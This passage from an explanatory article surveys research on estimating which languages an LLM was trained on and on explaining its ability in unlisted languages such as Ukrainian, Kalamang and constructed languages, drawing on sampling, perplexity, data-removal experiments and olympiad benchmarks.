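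They checked the method against Meta's figures for Llama 2 using Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of languages in two rankings and runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (every pair in the same order). The correlation was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Ignoring ties, 0.80 means that 90% of the pairs were in the right order. Two further runs of the larger model gave 0.70 and 0.71, or about 85% of pairs in the right order.

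The method's results also correlated with published corpora, at 0.71 for an OLMo model and a little above 0.6 for two LLM-jp models. The correlation was only about 0.6 for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, so the method suits base models best.

A rank correlation measures only the order of the languages, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three for every small language and still score well. The Llama 2 check is also weak because Meta used fastText too. If the classifier regularly mistakes one language for another, the same mistake appears in both sets of figures and the check won't reveal it.

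For Llama 3.1, 92.3% of the sampled text was English. The remaining 7.7% is close to Meta's figure of 8%, though code and mathematics complicate the comparison. Chinese made up 2.6% of the sequences and Japanese 1.8%, while German, French and Spanish each made up 0.2% or 0.3%. Yet Meta lists German, French and Spanish as supported languages, but not Chinese or Japanese. If the estimate is even roughly right, Llama 3.1 was trained on several times more text in some unlisted languages than in some listed ones.

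Takase and Honda don't give a separate figure for Ukrainian, but simple arithmetic shows how small a share their method could detect. The table assumes that a language makes up the same share of the model's output as of its training data, and that the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Share of training text | Tokens in a run of 15 trillion | Expected sequences out of 100,000 | Chance of seeing none |
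|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (Ukrainian in Llama 2) | 10.5 billion | 70 | almost zero |
| 0.005% | 750 million | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.001% | 150 million | 1 | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 15 million | 0.1 | 90% |

If Ukrainian had the same share as in Llama 2's training data, it would be easy to find. We would expect about 70 Ukrainian sequences in a sample of 100,000, though chance alone could move the count to anywhere between about 54 and 86. For a rarer language, finding no sequences is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. With none in 100,000, we can be 95% confident only that the language's share is below 0.003%, which in a training run of 15 trillion tokens could still be up to 450 million tokens.

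Classifier errors cause the opposite problem. If fastText mislabelled one sequence in 10,000 as some rare language, it would report ten sequences in a language the model had never written. Ten sequences are few enough for a speaker of the language to read.

The assumption that a model generates languages in the same proportions as its training data also holds only approximately. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes Data Proportion Detection, a method meant to correct for this. It combines the proportions in the generated text with a formula for how a model's prediction error depends on the training mix, and solves for the mix, so the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the accuracy of the formula.

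### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model which languages it supports. Mukherjee and colleagues asked five models, using twenty English wordings of the same request, including one that said the list was for procurement. Llama 4 Maverick named a single language in response to one wording and 183 to another. Meta says Llama 4's pre-training data includes 200 languages.

The researchers then asked each model to write a sentence in every language it had named, and used GlotLID to check the language of each sentence. In the table, "always" counts the languages a model named under all twenty wordings, and "ever" counts those it named at least once.

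| Model | Claimed always | Claimed ever | Confirmed always | Confirmed ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 25 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 33 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 9 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 1 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 7 | 35 |

Some of the models' claims were too broad and others too narrow. The check rejected 53 of the languages GPT-5.4 listed, although many of these rejections may be errors by the classifier, GlotLID. At the 81.4% accuracy measured earlier, GlotLID would reject about 35 of 187 languages even if every sentence were correct. Gemini never listed more than 18 languages, yet when asked to write in the least-resourced languages, it used the requested language at least as often as the other four models.

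Yes-or-no questions were not much more reliable. Models were asked whether they could write or speak languages in which they had already produced a confirmed sentence. Llama 4 Maverick answered yes only 64% of the time and Qwen 70%, while GPT-5.4 answered yes 99.5% of the time. Llama answered that it could not write or speak Welsh, but correctly translated a Welsh sentence into English. Those results don't quite contradict each other, because reading a language is easier than writing it. In a still weaker example from the paper, GPT-5.4 answered that it did not know Tagalog, but the question had called the language "Q34057", a database code.

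None of these questions is directly about the training data. A model cannot look up its training text, so its answer depends on what it has read about language models and on how its developers trained it to describe itself. A sentence confirmed to be correct is better evidence than the model's claim, but it shows only that the model has some ability in the language, not where that ability came from.

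### Measuring how well the model predicts a language

A model trained on a lot of Ukrainian should have a fairly low loss on new Ukrainian text. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. To measure loss, an outsider needs the model's token probabilities, which open-weight models provide and many closed ones don't.

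It is hard to decide what counts as a low loss, because tokenisers split languages differently, which makes per-token losses hard to compare. For example, nearly every Ukrainian letter is stored as two bytes, and the first is almost always one of the same two values. If a tokeniser splits Ukrainian into single bytes, every second byte is very easy to predict, so the average loss falls even though the model is no better at Ukrainian. It is fairer to compare the total loss on translations of the same passage.

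Some languages may also be harder to predict, even for a model trained on them. *Anything Goes?* (2025) compares how well GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design, learns real languages and artificial "impossible" ones. The real languages generally had lower perplexity, but some impossible ones had lower perplexity than some real ones. A single perplexity cut-off is therefore unlikely to show whether a model was trained on a language.

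A model's loss on a language can also fall without any more training text in that language. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares two small models trained on the same English data, one of which has an added mechanism for copying earlier tokens. The copying model's perplexity was only about 2% lower than the other model's on English, but 14% lower on Arabic and 22% lower on Mandarin, because it could copy names and words that had already appeared in the passage.

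Training on a related language can also lower the loss. A model trained on plenty of Russian can predict many Ukrainian words, names and word endings without having read any Ukrainian. To separate this effect from training on Ukrainian itself, researchers would need to compare the model in question with two otherwise identical models, one trained with Ukrainian and one without. Training these two models at the size of current ones would be expensive.

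A very high loss is more informative, because a model that predicts ordinary Ukrainian prose badly was probably trained on little of it. Testing whether a model was trained on a particular Ukrainian page is harder. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many such tests did little better than guessing when developers had removed duplicate pages from the training data.

### What the evidence supports when combined

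Three pieces of evidence together make it very likely that Meta deliberately trained Llama 3.1 on Ukrainian. Meta's documents mention training languages beyond the eight listed ones, multilingual text made up about 8% of the training tokens, and the merges added to the tokenizer include distinctively Ukrainian letters.

An outsider can also roughly estimate how much Ukrainian the model was trained on. Meta trained the largest version on 15.6 trillion tokens, of which about 1.25 trillion were multilingual. If about 1% of these were Ukrainian, as in FineWeb2, the total would be around 13 billion tokens. If the share were about 3.6%, as in the text identified as non-English in Llama 2's training data, it would be around 45 billion. The true number could lie outside this range, but tens of billions is a much better guess than zero.

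The evidence for Mistral 7B is weaker. Mistral did not name the training languages, and the main clue is the estimate that 0.6% of the text used to train the tokeniser was Ukrainian. The estimation method is less accurate on this type of tokeniser, but the result is consistent with how common Ukrainian is on the web. The model was therefore probably trained on some Ukrainian, and it would be inaccurate to call Ukrainian a new language for it. Finding fluent Ukrainian in text sampled from the base model without a prompt would strengthen the evidence. Finding a long passage copied word for word from an obscure Ukrainian website would show that the model was trained on Ukrainian text.

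Showing that a language was absent from the training data is much harder. A model might have no dedicated tokens for a language with a few million words online, write nothing in it across 100,000 samples, and still have been trained on every page of it. Unless the corpus is public, a researcher can report only that they found no sign of the language, along with the smallest share of the training data that their method would have detected.

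## Where does ability in an unlisted language come from?

Finding Ukrainian text in a model's training data does not prove that the model's ability in Ukrainian comes from that text. The model may be applying skills it learned in other languages, or the test may be so easy that a model can beat chance while understanding very little. To separate these explanations, some researchers have checked whether models do better in languages with more text in the data. Others have trained new models on data with some text removed. Removal is the stronger test, but it is expensive, so nearly all such experiments use small models.

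### Stray text in "English" corpora

By 2021, several teams had reported that models trained only on English worked surprisingly well in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) checked whether the training data was really all English. ("Contamination" here means text in other languages that was included incidentally, not test items.) They ran a language classifier on each line of six corpora used to train Google's BERT and T5 and Facebook's RoBERTa, except that for C4, the largest, they classified about a seventh of the documents and scaled up the result.

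Every corpus contained non-English text, from about 300,000 tokens in a collection of books to about 406 million in C4, despite C4's strict English filter. Non-English text made up only 0.78% of RoBERTa's training data and 0.22% of T5's. Albanian was the most common language after English in RoBERTa's data, with 42.5 million tokens, nearly all from one collection of news articles.

Blevins and Zettlemoyer then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most contained only non-English text, and a few contained a sentence with its translation. In C4, 4 of the 200 lines were errors, either English or not language. In a corpus of stories, 77 were errors, many of them snippets of dialogue. The classifier often mislabeled short lines of non-standard English, such as "Dere's buzzards circlin' ova dem trees" in the collection of books. The counts are therefore fairly reliable for web text and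 too high for fiction.

They also tested the models in about fifty languages. In one test, they left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on labelled sentences in each language to predict word classes (noun, verb and so on) from the model's internal numbers. For the standard-size models, the table shows the Spearman correlations of accuracy with the amount of text in the language and with the language's grammatical distance from English. Like Kendall's, Spearman's correlation compares rankings.

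| Model | Correlation with in-language tokens | Correlation with distance from English |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| BERT | 0.34 | −0.33 |
| T5 | 0.13 | −0.27 |

For RoBERTa, the amount of text mattered more than similarity to English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute the weaker results for BERT and T5 largely to their tokenisers. RoBERTa's tokeniser can represent any text because it can use single bytes. The other two replace unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" placeholder, which a model can't learn a language from. T5's tokeniser replaced 24% of Ukrainian tokens and about 40% of Greek and Arabic ones this way. When the researchers controlled for languages in non-Latin scripts, T5's correlation rose to 0.31. BERT also had much less non-English text to learn from, with 1.3 million tokens compared with RoBERTa's 222 million.

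The results for individual Slavic languages are less tidy. The baseline in the last column gives each word its most common class.

| Language | Tokens in BERT's data | BERT accuracy | Tokens in RoBERTa's data | RoBERTa accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 56,200 | 82% | 5.6 million | 92% | 84% |
| Russian | 18,000 | 84% | 1.0 million | 83% | 89% |
| Ukrainian | 3,500 | 78% | 70,700 | 65% | 72% |

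RoBERTa did much better than BERT in Polish, as we would expect, since it had a hundred times as much Polish text. In Ukrainian it had twenty times as much text as BERT but did worse than both BERT and the baseline. However, its 70,700 tokens of Ukrainian are at most about one novel, so we can infer little from this result about models trained on billions of tokens of Ukrainian. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained RoBERTa itself on the labelled sentences, its accuracy in Ukrainian rose to 94%, but those sentences gave it more Ukrainian text to learn from.

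Blevins and Zettlemoyer showed that a model's ability in a language tends to rise with the amount of stray text in that language, but this correlation may have other causes. The languages that turn up most often on English websites are mostly large European ones, which share an alphabet and many words with English. They may also have more labelled sentences for training the small classifier. Blevins and Zettlemoyer note that the obvious next step would be to retrain the models on text verified to be English only. They did not do this, because language classifiers miss some foreign text and there is too much to check by hand, so they did not measure how much ability would remain without the stray text.

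### BLOOMZ and the languages nobody meant to include

Researchers in the BigScience project trained BLOOM further on tasks such as answering questions and summarising, in its 46 listed languages, and called the result BLOOMZ. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2022) tested BLOOMZ in languages it had "never intentionally seen", including Thai, Turkish, Greek and Russian.

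The table gives average accuracy with instructions in English. In XNLI, the test that Xue and colleagues used for mT5, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the other tests, it picks the likelier cause or effect of an event (XCOPA), the right ending of a story (XStoryCloze) or the noun that a pronoun refers to (XWinograd). The last column shows mT0, a version of Google's mT5 with the same kind of further training. mT5's pre-training data included the languages missing from BLOOM's list.

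| Test | Chance level | BLOOMZ, listed languages | BLOOMZ, unlisted languages | mT0, the same unlisted languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 33% | 53.0% | 45.7% | 48.5% |
| XCOPA | 50% | 72.5% | 54.3% | 72.7% |
| XStoryCloze | 50% | 81.7% | 61.6% | 79.3% |
| XWinograd | 50% | 60.1% | 56.0% | 70.8% |

BLOOMZ beat chance on all four tests. Sutawika and colleagues suggest it had learned "higher-level capabilities that are both task- and language-agnostic". On this view, BLOOMZ learned in English or French what it means for one sentence to contradict another, and could apply that in Thai.

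They also looked for incidental data by identifying the language of each sentence in a random 1% of the documents in BLOOM's corpus. About 0.006% of the sentences were Thai, 0.03% Russian, 0.21% German and 0.54% Japanese. Over BLOOM's whole training run, those shares would come to roughly 20 million tokens of Thai, about 100 million of Russian and almost 2 billion of Japanese. Japanese, which is unlisted, thus had tens of thousands of times the share of Chitumbuka, which is listed. Some of these figures look doubtful, because four times as much text was classified as Haitian Creole as Russian, and much of that may be mislabelled French.

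The two explanations are compatible, because a model may learn enough Thai words from 20 million tokens to connect them with skills it learned elsewhere. Sutawika and colleagues could not separate the two, since they had no version of BLOOM trained without the stray Thai.

They did examine one way a model could pass XNLI without understanding the language: the two sentences may look more alike when the second follows from the first. In Thai, turning one sentence into the other took an average of 79 single-character edits when the second followed from the first, 82 when it contradicted the first, and 83 when it did neither. These differences are probably too small to explain the scores. Other shortcuts remain possible, such as matching names and numbers.

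The other tests suggest that BLOOMZ understood these languages poorly. On XCOPA it was only 4 points above chance, while mT0 scored 73% with less than a tenth as many parameters. XNLI was the only test where BLOOMZ came close to mT0, so the XNLI result alone overstates BLOOMZ's ability in these languages.

When the instructions were translated into the unlisted languages, BLOOMZ's XNLI score fell to 36.5%, just above chance. Its score in its listed languages also fell, from 53.0% to 37.6%, when the instructions were machine-translated. The drop in the unlisted languages is mostly due to BLOOMZ having been trained to follow instructions only in English, so it doesn't prove that the model couldn't read those languages.

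### Removing translations from PaLM's data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, trained models with some of the text removed. They wanted to know why PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, could translate although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. They split its training text into pieces of up to 2,048 tokens and searched for those that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, including Ukrainian.

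About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. Briakou and colleagues found more than 30 million translation pairs, with at least thousands for every language. The pairs were also good enough to train a separate translation system. They tested this with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100. A system trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs scored 37.3, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number from a standard dataset.

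Languages with more ordinary text also had more bilingual text, with a correlation of 0.94. This is a problem for studies like Blevins and Zettlemoyer's, because if a model does better in languages with more text, the cause could be the ordinary text, the bilingual text or both.

To separate them, Briakou and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens each. They first removed the translations, then all other bilingual text, and finally the rest of the non-English text. Each time, they replaced the removed text with other text to keep the total the same. The table shows BLEU scores for translation into English without worked examples. The "large" languages are French, German, Spanish and Italian, and the "medium" group has eleven languages, including Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese.

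| Training data | 1B model, large | 1B model, medium | 8B model, large | 8B model, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 13.0 |
| No translations | 5.1 | 0.8 | 22.2 | 10.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 1.0 | 22.4 | 11.9 |
| No non-English text | 1.1 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the training text, but removing them cut the small model's score in the large languages by more than half. The bigger model lost only about 2 points. It lost far more when the researchers removed the ordinary non-English text, so most of the benefit for that model came from ordinary text in each language.

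Even without that text, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.3 in the large languages. Briakou and colleagues found that it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet. It may have relied on these languages' similarity to English, or on foreign text that the filters had missed, but neither was enough for it to translate from Ukrainian.

The researchers also tested translation into English with five worked examples. The published scores for the last two conditions in that test are identical in every row, probably because of a copying error, so the paper's figure of 25.9 BLEU for a model trained without non-English text is best ignored.

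### Removing mixed-language pages

More recent work has repeated the experiment on public corpora. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters on FineWeb text. Each model learned English and one of French, German or Spanish, from up to 60 billion tokens per language. Some models were trained on the full corpus, and others on the corpus without the documents that mixed the two languages, which made up about 2% of it.

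Removing those documents cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Shao and colleagues then put back only the translated documents, about a seventh of what they had removed, and the score recovered to 20.2. When they instead put back pages that mixed languages without translating, such as forum threads, the score rose only to 12.4.

Part of the loss came from the model not following the task. Given a sample of English sentences to translate into German, the model trained on everything wrote German 87% of the time. The model trained without mixed documents did so 44% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. Its German translations were also vaguer, and in one of them "his kids" became "his family".

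Scores for understanding and reasoning barely changed when the mixed documents were removed. Some of these results are uninformative because the models were close to chance either way. On a test of recognising paraphrases, for instance, most scores were between 50% and 54%, and guessing would give 50%. Other results are more convincing, such as those on story endings in Spanish, where the model scored 62.3% with the mixed documents and 61.6% without them.

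Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, reached a similar result for Finnish, which is unrelated to English. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which translated sentence pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5%. All four models learned similar representations for English and Finnish sentences with the same meaning, and the degree of similarity was about the same in each. Leino and Tiedemann added no translated pairs to the 0% model's data, but they did not remove translations that already occur on ordinary web pages.

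Together these experiments suggest that small models need translations mainly to translate, and much less to use in one language what they learned in another. But every model had at least 35 billion tokens in each of its languages, so the results don't show where a model's Finnish or French comes from when nobody meant to include any in its training data.

### Do models learn the same things from different languages?

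Language-neutral skills would be more plausible if models trained on different languages organised what they learned in similar ways. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with models each trained on only one language. They gave pairs of models translations of the same sentences and compared the models' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.78 for matching sentences and 0.17 for shuffled sentence pairs. Similarity between the English and Amharic models was also well above the shuffled level.

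They then used translated sentences to find a single rotation that turned one model's internal numbers into the other's. When they inserted rotated numbers from an English model into a German one as it answered a question about capital cities, the German model usually switched to the English model's answer.

Incidental English text is an unlikely explanation here, because Zhou and colleagues checked the main non-English corpora and found at most 0.1% English in any of them. But each model was trained on up to about a gigabyte of text in its own language, and the match was weaker for models trained on less. The study therefore supports the idea that knowledge can carry over between languages, but does not show that a model can use that knowledge in a language that barely appears in its training data.

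### Removing a language's own text

Researchers have to remove a language's text from pre-training to find out how much a model's ability in that language depends on it. Leaving the language out of later training is much easier, but a high score may then reflect what the model had already learned. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark for sorting requests, describes a model trained without the task examples written specifically for Tamil, Bengali, Korean and Arabic. It scored 90.3% in those languages, against 93.2% for a model trained with all of the examples. The original multilingual model had scored 76.7% before this training, however, and the general examples included some text in the four languages, so the paper is right to call this "reduced exposure".

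*Language Exposure Matters* (2026) compares small models pre-trained on different mixes of English, Dutch and Chinese. Before any further training, a language's share of the mix explained about half of the variation in scores in that language. After further training, it explained 37% in English and Dutch and 14% in Chinese, so later training can partly hide differences in pre-training. Because the researchers chose the shares themselves, this is better evidence of cause than a correlation across languages in an existing corpus. However, raising one language's share lowers the others, and about half of the variation had other causes.

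In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues tested whether a model gets worse at other languages because it sees more English or because it sees less text in those languages. They trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English from 0% to 100%. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, more English meant less text in the other languages. The models' loss on those languages stayed fairly steady until English reached about 40%, then rose. In a second set of runs, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of non-English text and added English to it. Loss on the other languages hardly changed, even when English made up 60% of the data. The rise in the first set of runs therefore came from the missing text rather than the added English. Researchers can estimate how much text is enough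 using scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data.

Test scores in the other languages barely changed in either set of runs, even where loss rose. At least at this size, a model can evidently become worse at predicting a language before multiple-choice tests show it.

In another set of runs that included Ukrainian, Foroutan and colleagues gave a growing share of the data to English, Russian or both. Average loss on the other Slavic languages again stayed steady at first and rose once little of their text was left. None of these experiments removed Ukrainian alone. Briakou and colleagues removed all non-English text at once, and Foroutan and colleagues reduced all the smaller languages together. Some of the damage to Ukrainian may therefore have come from losing Polish or Belarusian text.

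## What can a model do in a language that is absent from its data?

Removing a language from the training data is too expensive for the largest models, so researchers have to test them on a language that is already absent from that data. They can use a real language with almost no text online, an invented language, or an ordinary language with its spelling disguised.

None of these guarantees that the language is absent from the training data. Incidental data can include a few pages in almost any language, and if a language is documented well enough to test, some of that documentation is probably online. Invented languages have fan sites and dictionaries. Disguising a language changes its words but leaves its grammar, which a model may still recognise.

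When a model does well in such a test, it may be using material in the prompt (the text a user gives it), its knowledge of related languages, or knowledge of the language itself from training. Common tests differ in which of these can help:

| Test | Material in the prompt | Related languages | Knowledge of the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation with no help | no | yes | yes |
| Translation of Kalamang with a grammar book | yes | hardly | hardly |
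| Puzzle in a real language | yes | yes | yes |
| The same puzzle without its examples | no | yes | yes |
| The same puzzle in disguised spelling | yes | hardly | hardly |

### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Kalamang is an endangered language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. According to the newsletter post *true zero shot mt*, it suits a test of translation in an unseen language because it is essentially missing from pre-training data, has no close relative with many speakers, and uses the Latin alphabet. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues built such a test, called *Machine Translation from One Book*. The model receives a grammar book of about 500 pages, a bilingual word list and, as *Cartridges* (2025) describes, 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. It then translates new sentences in both directions.

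*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the main scores for translation into Kalamang. The scores are in chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one. The original model, whose prompt could not hold the whole book, scored 45.8. A linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the entire book in its prompt, scored 59.1 in 2024.

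The comparison with the linguist is weak. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, point out that the test had only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and that the linguist could have learned from the test sentences during the test. For the Gemini result, a person who was not fluent in Kalamang rated both the model's translations and their own.

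Kalamang may not be fully absent from the training data either. According to *SIEVE* (2026), essentially the only Kalamang material on the internet is the grammar book that the test uses. One simple check is to have the model translate without giving it any material. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 11.0 into Kalamang and 12.7 into English this way, so it had evidently learned very little Kalamang. Newer models need the same check because the book and the test have now been public for years.

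Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its grammatical explanations separately to find out which part was useful. Their scores are in chrF++, which also compares words and pairs of words, so they are not comparable with the chrF scores above.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
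| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentence pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations make up about four fifths of the book but were much less useful than the examples. Even a word list alone was more useful than the explanations. Adding the explanations to the examples raised the score by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English. Aycock and colleagues attribute the gain to vocabulary, because across all their prompts the score rose with the proportion of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. The explanations probably helped as much as they did because they quote Kalamang words.

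Grammatical information may still have helped in another form. The book's examples come with glosses, which give the meaning or grammatical role of each part of a word. When Aycock and colleagues gave Gemini the sentence pairs, it scored 26.6 translating into Kalamang without glosses and 33.7 with them, but glosses brought no such gain translating into English. Since glosses also translate individual words, we can't tell from this result whether the grammar or the vocabulary helped.

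The sentence pairs were nearly as useful to a much smaller model. A Meta translation model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained further on about 1,200 pairs from the book. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but only 28.6 when translating into English.

Grammatical information helped slightly more when the task was about grammar. Aycock and colleagues had Gemini write glosses for Kalamang, using the book's examples and a structured list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order. Gemini glossed 46.1% of word parts correctly, compared with 45.4% when given the examples alone and 40.1% when given the whole book.

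Sentence pairs also helped most in tests of other languages, including Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in Nigeria and neighbouring countries. For the Kanuri test, Shaw and colleagues scanned a 1981 grammar that nobody had digitised before, so the models can't have trained on it, although they may have trained on other Kanuri text. The grammar alone was not enough, and the models conveyed the meaning of a sentence better than they wrote natural Kanuri.

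### Puzzles with and without memory

In a linguistics olympiad, school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. Each puzzle contains everything a solver needs, so a model could in principle solve it without having read any of the language. But a model that already knows the language can answer without working out the rules from the examples.

*LINGOLY*, a 2024 benchmark by Bean and colleagues, has 1,133 problems in more than 90 mostly low-resource languages. To detect memorisation, it compares each model's scores with and without the examples. The best model in 2024 scored 38.7% on the harder problems.

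Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LingOly-TOO*, added a second control by disguising the spelling in 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. They replaced the letters according to rules that kept each puzzle solvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. Replacing vowels at random would destroy that pattern, so they kept such pairs together. The letters e and i might become o and u, for instance. Each puzzle had up to six disguised versions.

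| Model and test | Original spelling | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, complete puzzle | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, key information removed | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, key information removed | 5% | 3% |

Removing the examples shows how well a model can do from memory and guessing alone. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples. Disguising the spelling shows how much memory helps when the model also has the examples. Memory can help more in this case, because a few familiar words make the examples easier to interpret.

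Strange spelling makes a puzzle harder for anyone, so the fall from 59% to 48% is not all due to lost memory. Khouja and colleagues gave six fairly easy puzzles to 172 people, who scored 5.7% lower on the disguised versions. On the same puzzles, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, fell by 5.8%. For these models and puzzles, the disguise alone could explain the whole drop.

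Some of the largest drops were in widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 percentage points on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and by 57 on an Italian one. Knowledge of the language is a more likely cause than memory of the published answers, because scores also dropped on five puzzles that were not yet online. However, a disguise also hides resemblances to other languages. If researchers disguised Ukrainian, a model could no longer use its knowledge of Russian or Polish either, so the drop would not show how much Ukrainian it knew.

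*Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tests translation from Manchu, a language of north-eastern China, with and without a cipher replacing its letters. Every model did worse with the cipher, so all of them had apparently seen some Manchu in training. Most did only slightly worse and must have relied mainly on the dictionary and other material in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3's results fell further, perhaps because its large Chinese training corpus included more Manchu.

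It is harder to tell whether a model is relying on memory when a puzzle is nearly complete. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, deleted one example at a time from 53 UK puzzles and told models to answer "N/A" if they lacked information. In 46 puzzles, at least one question depended on a word that appeared in only one example. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely declined to answer, even when that example was gone. For 21 puzzles, Gemini judged a version with one example deleted to be unsolvable, but scored at least as well on it as on the original.

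Gemini may have remembered the answers, or it may have rebuilt the missing words from parts that appear elsewhere. The scores also cover whole puzzles, including questions that the deletion did not affect, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the model answered the damaged question correctly.

The newest results cannot be explained by remembered answers, because the organisers had kept the test problems secret. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The official jury graded five systems without knowing which had written each solution. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, well above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have placed fourth among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. A combination of four mid-size open models did worse than half of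 the contestants, even though the researchers had picked its best answer to each question.

The best models can therefore work out the rules of an unfamiliar language about as well as the strongest students, and the low scores from 2024 came from older models. The languages, which included Central Alaskan Yup'ik and Komnzo, may have been in the training data. Sánchez and colleagues found that the leading models might know something about some of them, but that this did not significantly help. With only five puzzles, a small benefit would be hard to detect.

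### Invented languages

Constructed languages make it easier to separate a model's knowledge of a language from the help it gets from related ones, because some have borrowed vocabularies and others have invented ones. In Interlingua, "All human beings are born free" is "Tote le esseres human nasce libere", which anyone who knows French or Spanish can mostly read. Kotava's invented words don't resemble those of other languages, and the same sentence is "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf".

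*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on translation between English and 21 constructed languages. The table gives average chrF++ scores for the ten open-weight models.

| Vocabulary | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed from natural languages | 21.3 | 35.2 |
| Invented | 9.2 | 14.5 |

The open models' scores on languages with invented vocabularies are close to those of Gemini 1.5 Flash in Kalamang when it is given no help. The test sentences differ, but the open models probably knew very little of these languages. Their better scores on languages with borrowed vocabularies must come partly from the natural languages those words were taken from.

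Direct exposure seems to matter too. Jeong and colleagues searched the public training corpus of OLMo 2 for eight-token sequences from each language. Among languages with borrowed vocabularies, those with more matches had higher translation scores. The correlations were 0.73 in one translation direction and 0.56 in the other. They found no such pattern among languages with invented vocabularies, but only five of the 21 languages are in that group, which is too few to show that exposure makes no difference.

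Adding dictionary entries to the prompt for translation into English raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by an average of 9.8 points for invented vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. As with Kalamang, the entries helped most when the model could translate few of the words without them.

### Understanding a language and producing it

In most of the constructed languages, models translated into English better than from it. To understand a sentence, a model can use resemblances to languages it was trained on, but to write one it needs the exact words. For example, a model trained on Polish may infer from *dziękuję* that Ukrainian *дякую* means "thank you", but it could not reliably derive the Ukrainian word from the Polish one.

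Toki Pona, a language of about 130 words, was an exception. Two large closed models averaged 52.1 when translating into it and 34.5 when translating from it into English. Jeong and colleagues explain that the language is hard to interpret because each word has many possible meanings. Its small vocabulary also makes a wrong translation more likely to share words with the right one, which may have raised the score for translating into Toki Pona.

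The largest test of this difference is *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026). The Meta team built translation models for about 1,600 languages, some by training Llama 3 further, and compared them with existing models on Bible passages in 1,560 languages. When translating from English, every existing model produced nearly random output for all but its best 300 to 400 languages. The new models stayed above that level for about 1,200 languages, and for all 1,600 when translating into English.

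Existing models could often interpret languages that they could not write. In another of the team's tests, which did not use the Bible, this gap was wider for languages with less text. The scores are chrF++ for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B.

| Resource level of the other language | Into English | From English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64.6 | 63.6 | 1.0 |
| Low | 33.6 | 26.0 | 7.6 |
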